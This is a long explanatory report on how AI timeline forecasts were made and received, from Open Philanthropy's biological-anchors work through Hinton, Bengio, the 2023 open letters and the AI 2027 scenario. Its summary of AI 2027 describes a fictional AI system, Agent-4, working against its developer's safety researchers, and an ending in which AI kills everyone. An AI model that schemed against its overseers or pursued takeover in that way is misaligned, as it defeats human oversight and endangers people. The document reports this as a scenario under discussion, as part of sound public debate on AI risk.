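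Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. His median was about ten years later than Cotra's, which fits Yudkowsky's recollection that the foundation's leaders tended to expect later dates than she did. Karnofsky was averaging her report with surveys and with other methods that gave later dates. Yet *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* records him noting that the probabilities in those reports were for systems at least as capable as the one he had in mind, so they probably understated the chance of his. Someone might handle the evidence this way to seem moderate, or simply because they trusted no single method.

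Replying to comments on her 2022 revision, Cotra said there was value in showing outsiders that transformative AI "really could be soon" and that thinking so was neither crazy nor science fiction. A foundation that wanted to persuade sceptics had an incentive to publish a careful, moderate forecast, but also an incentive to publish an alarming one, since a near date would have made its grants look more urgent.

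### Why the charge is hard to test

The accusation that Cotra unconsciously shaded her forecast later fits almost any evidence. Social pressure can explain why she accepted weak reasons or why she looked for strong ones. Her estimates of algorithmic progress and hardware prices both erred towards a late date, and she ignored that companies would train their systems for longer. But this pattern proves little, because people were looking for mistakes that would explain a late forecast.

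Private estimates from the time would be better evidence, and one set is now public. In 2017 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked some of its well-known staff to draw their probabilities for AGI over time, without seeing each other's answers. Ord reported the eight medians under Yudkowsky's post: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. He concluded that Yudkowsky was wrong to include Oxford in his complaint.

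The figures also support part of the complaint. Six of the eight expected AGI by 2035, far earlier than published researchers expected the stricter HLMI, and Ord seems to have disclosed the figures only eight years later. But the silence may have had nothing to do with reputation. A participant in the LessWrong discussion remembered a private talk in 2018 in which about two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. An outsider couldn't distinguish self-censorship meant to avoid starting a race from silence caused by fear of ridicule.

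Dated drafts would help most in judging whether stigma affected the 2020 report. Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, and if successive drafts showed her changing inputs whenever the median moved away from 2050, it would be hard to dispel the suspicion that she was avoiding an embarrassing date. Reviewers' comments could show whether she gave way more readily to people who wanted a later date. Some are public, including an April 2020 review by the economist David Roodman. According to the summary quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, his main criticism was of the draft's "ecumenical" approach, so he was objecting to the method rather than to an embarrassing date. Estimates that staff wrote down privately in 2019 or 2020, as Ord's colleagues did in 2017, would be stronger evidence than the comments. If most of them were near 2035, the foundation was promoting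 a later date than its own people believed. Medians near 2050 would mean that the published forecast was sincere.

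## Hinton, Bengio and the open letters of 2023

Yudkowsky thought the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had changed which forecasts earned contempt. In the spring and summer of 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had once thought Legg's date of 2028 crazy, publicly gave ranges that began at about 2028. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, so critics couldn't plausibly say they didn't understand the technology.

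### Hinton's reasons

Hinton gave a short timeline while he still worked at Google. In March 2023 he told CBS that until quite recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, and that it might now be "20 years or less", according to the University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI*. When the interviewer said that some people thought it could be five years and asked whether that was silly, Hinton said he wouldn't completely rule that out now.

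Hinton gave his earlier estimate from memory, and it varied a little. DW reported that in May 2023 he told the *New York Times* he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away".

An NPR report carried by Connecticut Public (2023) traced Hinton's change of mind to a Google chatbot that seemed to understand a joke, and to his realising that AI able to outperform people was much closer than he had thought. Hinton told The Spectator he was shocked that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. For 49 of the 50 years he had worked on neural networks, he had assumed that brains were better than digital intelligence. He now suspected the opposite, because thousands of copies of a program can each learn something different and share it instantly, while people have to teach each other, which he called "a slow and painful business".

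This is a reason to think that machines could overtake people, but it doesn't show when, and explaining a joke is only one skill. Hinton expected the crucial time to come in five to 20 years, but in an interview carried by Technology Times he wouldn't rule out "a year or two", or 100 years. Nick Frosst, who had worked with him at Google and co-founded the AI company Cohere, didn't think AGI was close. Hinton had once held the same view, according to News On 6's *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential*.

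Hinton gave The Spectator three reasons for leaving Google. He was 75 and found technical work harder, he wanted to praise Google's conduct without seeming to speak as an employee, and he wanted to avoid the "inevitable self-censorship" of working for an organisation. He also wrote on Twitter that he hadn't left to criticise the company, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

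This is rare first-hand testimony of self-censorship. But Hinton was describing caution about his employer's interests. He didn't say he had ever hidden a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, and his CBS interview suggests he hadn't needed to.

### Bengio's reasons

Bengio had thought that human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". He wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found them, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was clearly better at deliberate reasoning, probably mostly because of more computing power and better or longer training. Bengio had argued in his papers that reasoning needed ingredients that such systems lacked, and he had been working for over two years on a way to supply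 them. If scale alone had closed part of the gap and his method might close more, his old estimate no longer made sense. He now put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence.

In another post that year, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio gave the same range as a 95% interval for superhuman intelligence and said his earlier estimate had been 20 to 100 years. He evidently wasn't treating the percentages as precise. Even so, he was much more confident than Hinton, who said in a 2024 lecture, according to Analytics India Magazine, that there was a 50% chance of AI becoming smarter than people within 20 years. News reports that gave both men's forecasts as "five to 20 years" left out this difference.

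Bengio, unusually, has examined why he had not worried earlier. In 2019 he read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He followed the argument but carried on as before, partly because he thought the danger was far off. He described himself as "somehow looking the other way". He wrote that most people want to believe their work does good and find it painful to think it could be greatly destructive, so they brush the thought aside or find a reassuring argument. TIME reported that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust, and he compared the experience to being told that "you've been actually building a bomb".

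A distant date for human-level AI was one of these reassuring arguments. This pressure towards long timelines differs from stigma because it would affect even a researcher who never told anyone her forecast. Anonymity wouldn't remove it, so it could have influenced the AI Impacts surveys. Bengio mentioned that it is hard to accept having been wrong "in the eyes of others", but he didn't say that fear of colleagues had kept him quiet. He said he changed his forecast because the systems improved.

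### Two statements without a date

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, as it appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and the letter replied, "That point is now."

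Within three days, more than 2,000 people, including Bengio and Elon Musk, had signed the letter. Some signatures were fake, including those of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Hinton didn't sign. He told The Spectator there was no chance of a pause, because China wouldn't stop.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. Hinton and Bengio headed the list, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

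Neither statement gave a date for human-level AI. Somebody who expected it in 2090 could have signed the May statement. The March letter's call for an immediate pause does suggest that danger is near, but the danger need not be AGI. Bengio wrote that he signed the letter because he had realised that bad actors could exploit systems like GPT-4, and that within a few years more powerful ones could cause catastrophes through carelessness, malice or loss of control. The signatures therefore show that hundreds of researchers were willing to sign warnings of catastrophe, but not how many of them expected human-level AI soon.

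One reply focused on the statement's lack of a date. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), on the website of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and gave the example of the nuclear threat, which the war in Ukraine had made urgent. It also argued that the company heads among the signatories should shut down their data centres at once if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

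The executives' answer to the second point was that a company that stops alone leaves the race to its competitors. Hinton said that Ilya Sutskever was quite concerned but didn't think OpenAI would solve the problem by stopping its research. Bengio's answer to the first point was that societies and governments adapt slowly, so they may have to start preparing now for something ten years away.

### Fearmongering and hype

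The March letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper whose title describes language models as programs that stitch together plausible text without understanding it. On 31 March four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute and accused the letter's organisers of "fearmongering and AI hype" (DAIR, 2023).

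A warning can be called "hype" because a person who says that a program may outwit humanity is claiming that the program is very powerful. DAIR argued that such language makes people trust the output of systems like ChatGPT too readily and blame the machine for what its makers do. It said that companies were already taking people's data and exploiting workers, that synthetic media were reproducing systems of oppression, and that a few people were gaining power over everyone else. DAIR wanted rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute.

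DAIR also said these hypothetical risks were the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority. That label may fit the Future of Life Institute, but it doesn't fit Bengio well, because he was worried about the next few years and had helped write a 2017–18 declaration on responsible AI that dealt with present harms.

Critics used similar language after Hinton resigned. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, named him and warned against "sci-fi dressed up as science". In June, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that the spectre of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry", and compared this to a magician's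 sleight of hand.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, focused less than these critics on present harms and more on what the technology could do. He wrote in May 2023 that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it didn't exist. He thought it premature to discuss how to make such a system safe before anyone had a basic design for even dog-level AI. In October he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would hurt open research, and said that Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition. Meta released its models for others to use, so it stood to lose from such rules.

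The argument that these forecasts serve commercial interests is strongest against Altman and Hassabis, whose companies needed investors. Hinton had just left Google and Bengio was a university professor, so only LeCun's version applies to them, in which sincere people help a company's cause without meaning to. Even then, a forecast that helps a company may still be right.

The complaint about thin evidence is harder to answer. When The Spectator pressed Hinton on how likely AI was to wipe out billions of people, he said that someone with very little understanding of two alternatives should say 50%. A figure chosen that way reflects ignorance and is not an estimate. Bengio conceded that there were no statistics on machines more intelligent than people and no reliable models of the next decade.

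Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that *Nature*'s editors had misjudged how much evidence a warning needs. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He drew a comparison with NASA, whose managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. In 1986 managers overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could make the *Challenger*'s seals fail, and seven people died. Price admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because those engineers had designed the part in question and AGI wasn't about to launch.

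Price's principle supports taking Hinton and Bengio seriously, but it doesn't make the dates they predict more likely. It also depends on the warning coming from people with expertise, as he acknowledged, since otherwise anyone could block anything by imagining a big enough disaster.

### Testing the distraction argument

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the claim that talk of extinction draws the public's attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. They assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the headlines uniform, they had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times*.

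Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If the distraction argument is right, people who read about extinction should have rated the immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the difference between the two groups' ratings.

| Experiment | Participants | AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5 scale) | Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10 scale) | Impact of immediate harms (1–10 scale) |
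|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | not asked | not asked |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | not asked | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that some results would look significant by luck. After that correction, only the +0.18 was clearly significant, and it goes against the distraction argument. The −0.42, which supports the argument, narrowly missed the usual threshold and disappeared in the larger June experiment. The headlines did raise belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In every group of the June experiment, participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

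Hoes and Gilardi call the existential-risk narrative "largely speculative", so they had no obvious wish to defend it. But their participants, all volunteers on a paid research website, read a few headlines once and answered questions immediately afterward. By 2024 most of them had probably seen a year of news about AI and extinction, so any distraction might have affected the control group too.

The critics were worried about regulators as well as newspaper readers. DAIR wanted regulators to act on data and labour, and *Nature* feared that companies would escape regulation. Legislators can hold only so many hearings and newspapers have only so many pages, and an opinion survey can't show how they divide them. Price thinks that regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, and Bengio wants a framework that covers all the risks.

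The distraction argument is strongest if catastrophic AI is far off, because preparing for a catastrophe five years away would be a present problem too. Critics who called powerful AI "imaginary", "hypothetical" or "science fiction" implied that it was not near, without defending a date. Anyone who publicly said "five to 20 years" contradicted that forecast and could be accused of hype. Yet the critics would probably have been no kinder to a warning about 2090, which would have seemed an even worse distraction. This suggests that they were penalising the warning of catastrophe more than the early date.

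### Who was protected

The label did Hinton and Bengio little harm. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and Bengio was chosen to lead an international scientific report on AI safety that the British government commissioned. Journalists were often deferential. After Hinton appeared on CBS's *60 Minutes* in October 2023, Marcus, in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, complained of "way too many softballs" and said he couldn't imagine a political interview so soft. Price found *Nature*'s dismissiveness surprising given the academic standing of its targets. The two men's eminence seems to have protected their careers and access to the public, but not to have prevented the insults.

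Gebru suffered clearer professional harm than either of them. She left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which criticised large language models. She says the company fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

Criticism did not lead Hinton or Bengio to push their forecasts later. Fortune reported that by 2025 Hinton was saying AGI could arrive in ten years or less. In June 2026 he predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade and perhaps match Einstein within about 20 years (Fortune, 2026). Bengio has since put catastrophic harms "three to 10 or 20 years" away. In the Futurism article that cites this figure, the journalist Alex Reisner again criticises him for neglecting present harms, such as fake videos and chatbots' effects on mental health.

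It is much less clear whether Hinton and Bengio made it safer for junior researchers to give early dates. Kuran's theory suggests that they should have, since each prominent person who speaks lowers the expected penalty for the next. A doctoral student whose supervisor laughed at "ten years" could now answer that Hinton thought it possible. But no survey seems to have asked junior researchers about this before and after the spring of 2023, and no junior researcher seems to have said publicly that the letters changed what they felt able to say.

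The indirect evidence is mixed. In August 2023 two doctoral researchers, Brauner and Chan, wrote under their own names in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the risk of extinction and present harms both deserved attention. They had little to fear, however, since both already worked on AI safety and Chan was at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. A month earlier, the *Washington Post* had reported on students at Stanford and other elite universities who were organising around the risk of extinction. It called the risk "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who thought the students' claims sounded "closer to a religion than research".

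## The reception of AI 2027

Hinton and Bengio gave ranges about 15 years wide, and neither of the 2023 open letters gave a date. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story that gave a month for each step towards superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote it. Kokotajlo had written internal reports at OpenAI on how a race to AGI might unfold, and he left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by the think tank RAND. Larsen had founded an AI policy group, Dean was studying computer science at Harvard, and Alexander volunteered to make their draft enjoyable to read.

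### What the authors predicted

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that stands in for the leading American AI laboratories. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, so each system helps build the next. The systems pass four milestones in 2027.

| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
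| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every intellectual task in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. The copies share limited computing power for experiments, but they still make a year's progress in algorithms every week. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival and AI kills everyone by mid-2030. In the other, it slows down and people stay in control.

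The AI 2027 team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, where people act out a crisis, and took comments from more than 100 readers. They also built two models of when the first milestone would arrive. One extended METR's trend in the length of programming tasks AI can complete. The other estimated when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, then added time for each way real work is harder than the test.

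For each later milestone, AI 2027 estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it alone, then shortened that time according to how much AI would be helping. It warned that progress from the first milestone to the last could be up to five times slower or faster than in its story. It gave its dates for 2025 and 2026 with much more confidence than those for 2027, because the earlier ones mostly extended existing trends.

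### The year in the title

The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began drafting in January 2024. By publication it was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland explains that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

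A forecast's most likely year can come well before its median when the forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 15% in 2028, and spreads the other 50% thinly over the following decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2028, and she thinks there is a 65% chance that 2027 will end without AGI. If she writes a story in which AGI arrives in 2027, she should expect that date to be too early.

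Readers could easily mistake 2027 for the authors' prediction, because the authors gave mixed signals. Alexander subtitled his Astral Codex Ten announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and the team's published forecasts for the first milestone included one from an outside group, FutureSearch, with a median of 2032. But Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that he and his colleagues predicted AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". The team did not add a note to the website explaining the difference between their most likely year and their medians until November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

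### Criticism on the merits

The *New York Times* column, which also appeared as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), quoted Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for AI, as Oren Etzioni did at the time of his 2016 poll. Farhadi said he favoured forecasts, but that this one didn't "seem to be grounded in scientific evidence" or in how AI was actually developing. The columnist agreed that powerful AI was coming soon, but he wasn't convinced that a superhuman programmer would automatically pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence. He also distrusted forecasts in which progress never hits a bottleneck, though he still thought the exercise was worth doing.

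In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus complained that *AI 2027* described one future in detail without estimating how likely any other was. He compared its appeal to an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which many people thought a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Adding a detail makes a story more vivid but cannot make it more probable. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 35% chance of happening.

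Lifland accepted the trade-off in his AXRP interview, saying that vague claims are more likely to be true but that working out a specific hypothesis in detail is useful even if it is unlikely. Marcus was partly wrong, since AI 2027 included probabilities for a range of dates. It did not give probabilities for the plot, including the theft of an AI system by Chinese spies and the split between the two endings.

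The most thorough critic was titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who had planned to ignore the scenario and wait for it to fail. But it kept spreading, and a YouTube video about it drew millions of views, so titotal examined the code behind its forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. Titotal found little evidence for the model's structure, and found that some parts of the code didn't match the authors' written description.

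One of the main disputes was over the assumption that AI's time horizon might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 60 months. A model with these numbers reaches any milestone within five years, however long the required tasks are and however short the tasks that AI can do today. The early date therefore comes mostly from this assumption, and titotal thought the choice of curve was arbitrary.

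Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They gave titotal $500 for finding mistakes, apologised for a graph that didn't show a typical run of their model, and dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. Lifland agreed that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary, but he still thought faster-than-exponential growth was plausible and had given it a 45% chance in the original model. He estimated that someone who ruled it out but accepted the rest of the model would still get a more than 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He also thought theirs was the least bad model available and challenged others to build a better one.

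Another reader suggested that the authors had tuned the model's inputs until it supported what they already believed, much as Yudkowsky had said of Cotra's report. Lifland said he had tried not to do this, but had probably done it to some extent. He also explained why he hadn't prominently warned readers that the model depended heavily on judgment. He was afraid that people outside his community would then dismiss it as useless, though he suspected that this might be a rationalisation. Such a fear would have put a small pressure on him to sound more certain than he was.

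The pseudonymous critique by titotal contributed to a later change in Lifland's forecast. Lifland first wrote that titotal's points wouldn't move the authors' median much, then corrected himself to say that they might. In July 2025 he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections to the model and a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools.

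A separate post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, argued that the scenario repeatedly misdescribes the research it cites. Its main example was a passage about training a new AI system to quickly imitate what an older one can do with a lot of time and many copies. This criticism was also about evidence, and would have been equally serious if the scenario had been set twenty years later.

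### Labels and attention

Some of the dismissals were cruder. Marcus also called AI 2027 a "work of fiction" and some of its conclusions "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". The first phrase is accurate, since AI 2027 is written as a story, and he gave his reasons elsewhere in the same critique. A critic on LessWrong made the commercial charge, arguing that the story was just what OpenAI would want its investors to hear because it justified spending enormous sums now on research that would pay for itself later. This charge explains who might benefit from the forecast better than it explains why the forecast was written, since Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in protest and the company in the story loses control of its own product.

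In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat opened an interview by welcoming Kokotajlo as "herald of the apocalypse". Kokotajlo thanked him for the introduction, "I suppose". Douthat, who had read the report when it came out and spent about two hours thinking dark thoughts about the future, then asked him about the forecast at length. The label did Kokotajlo no harm in this case, and probably helped to attract an audience for the interview.

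Other responses were friendly. Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario in a quotation on its website, though he added that nobody had a crystal ball. The forecast also reached the White House, where officials later used "doomer" as an insult. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a *Guardian* article, reported that Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in a May 2025 interview while discussing competition with China. In July 2026, Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* stated that Vance had read it. Neither article reported that he accepted its dates or changed a policy because of it.

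None of the authors seems to have lost a job or funding because of AI 2027, and the early date it forecast helped make it news. That attention is the kind of prize that Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory associates with standing apart from the crowd.

### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland posted in January 2026, includes a table of selected past median forecasts the two made for when AGI will arrive.

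| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo both once had long timelines for AGI. In 2021 Lifland gave late dates partly because he thought people interested in AI were biased or selected towards early ones. He moved his forecast to 2035 in mid-2024, and now attributes part of that change to spending time around people with shorter timelines. By the time AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028, partly because of the models behind the scenario but mainly because Lifland's argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work convinced him.

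At the end of December 2025 the group released a new model of AI progress, and newspapers reported its later dates. The *Guardian* wrote that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* called the revision a new "doom timeline". The expert quoted in that headline was Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who disagreed with the scenario's dates and had said AI could be humanity's last technology only if people failed to make it safe. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "doomsayer" in its subheading.

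The least accurate version appeared in an *Inc.* article that survives on a blog. In *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, Sheridan (2026) wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027, and that the authors were now "going back on their predictions". In the scenario itself, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, and people die out in only one of the two endings, in 2030.

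Sheridan also wrote that Kokotajlo now expected superintelligence in 2034. That date came from the new model's website, which by default showed results for Lifland's assumptions. Several papers compared results like this with the 2027 dates in the story, but Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years since publication. These comparisons mixed up two people's views, and compared the most likely year in an old forecast with a result calculated from the middle values of a new one.

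The authors accepted part of the blame because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions first. One of them said in the comments under the LessWrong copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they had written to all of the publications. Only one had replied, and it denied that its article contained any errors.

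The *Guardian* article was more careful than its headline. It explained that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors expected later dates. But it also treated the revision as a sign of wider doubts that AGI was imminent, and quoted Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, who said that many others had been moving their dates later because AI's abilities were so uneven.

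Three months later the authors moved their dates earlier again, in their first quarterly update of 2026. Their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved them slightly earlier still, and they said they were somewhat more confident because their model and evidence had improved. Neither change seems to have produced a run of headlines like January's. The group was next in the news in July, for a policy proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 rather than for a forecast.

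One explanation for the uneven coverage is that editors like stories about forecasters backing down and were less interested in Kokotajlo partly changing his mind back. Another is that the January revision came with a new model and a post by Kokotajlo on X conceding that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, which gave reporters something to write about. Because 2027 was in the title, his move from 2028 to 2030 also seemed to abandon his best-known claim, while his later move to an earlier date took him only part of the way back to it.

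### How the predictions have done

The AI Futures Project first graded its own forecast in 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared actual progress with the scenario's pace and found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted. The project later put the figure at about 75%.

The aggregate depends on how the results are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so a simple average of all 15 gave 75% even in the first grading. The authors preferred to average by category, which gave between 58% and 66%, because they wanted to know how capable the systems were rather than how much computing power companies had bought.

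Some predictions did badly. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. AI also sped up research at the companies by less than predicted, mostly because the authors later lowered their estimate of the initial effect. Other predictions did better. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, though its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.

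The length of programming tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the speed predicted by a typical run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the speed shown in the faulty graph for which they had apologised. The same progress could therefore count as a success or a clear miss, depending on whether one grades the forecast the authors meant to make or the one readers saw.

Most of the descriptive predictions in AI 2027 held up. It predicted that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use, while specialised coding agents quietly changed how programmers worked. It wrongly predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and its authors later put the real lead at two months at most.

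At 65% of the predicted speed, the story's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and the number of researchers to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, which is still a short timeline. But their grading covered nine months, the part of the forecast they had trusted most. The scenario's most controversial claim, that AI will make AI research many times faster, comes later in the story and was not tested in 2025. The authors also chose what to count and how to weight it, though they published their spreadsheet.

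### Crying wolf

The 2025 LessWrong post "Consider chilling out in 2028" proposed that anyone focused on AI catastrophe should stop and reconsider if 2028 still felt much like the present. Its writer expected people to say instead that AGI was coming a little later than they had thought but was still just around the corner. If forecasters do this several times, the public may stop listening and ignore a warning that turns out to be right. Kokotajlo replied in the discussion that he had meant the date he gave.

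His reply answers the accusation that he chose an early date to frighten people. The boy who cried wolf was lying, whereas a forecaster who honestly gives a 50% chance by a certain date should expect to be too early about half the time. But even if the forecast is sincere, a listener in 2028 may remember the date and not the probability.

If 2027 ends without AGI, how much trust the authors lose will depend on what people think they predicted. Suppose a listener trusts two forecasters equally. The first gave AGI a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, as in the earlier example, and the second gave it 5%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the listener should split her trust about 41 to 59, because the first forecaster gave that outcome a 65% chance and the second gave it 95%. This is a modest loss for the first forecaster. But if the listener wrongly believes that the first forecaster gave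 AGI a 90% chance, she will split her trust about 10 to 90. The title AI 2027 encourages this mistake, so a result that should only slightly weaken the authors' case could look like a refutation.

If AGI arrives in 2029, people who remember only the title "AI 2027" may conclude that the authors were wrong, although Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. A scenario called "AI 2028" would have matched Kokotajlo's median, but not Lifland's, and would have faced the same problem a year later. Leaving out the year would have avoided the problem, but the authors wanted dates precise enough for others to check.

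Forecasters who expect such treatment may respond by saying less, as NASA did after its 1992 ozone warning. AI 2027 instead added a paragraph about its uncertainty to its foreword, said it would update its dates regularly, and has since moved them earlier twice.

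## "Doomer" and "hype" in Washington and the press, 2025–2026

On 11 February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, the new US administration's vice president, JD Vance, told other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris that they had been too worried about AI. According to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, he said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that people at such conferences were often "too self-conscious, too risk-averse". The Washington Times (2025) also quoted him as saying that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

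Vance's speech at the 2025 AI summit attacked caution and regulation, but someone who expected AGI by 2028 could have given it. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists his four priorities as keeping American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making AI's growth good for workers. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes his warning that regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it’s taking off". He also acknowledged that his position didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", as Hodges (2025) noted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

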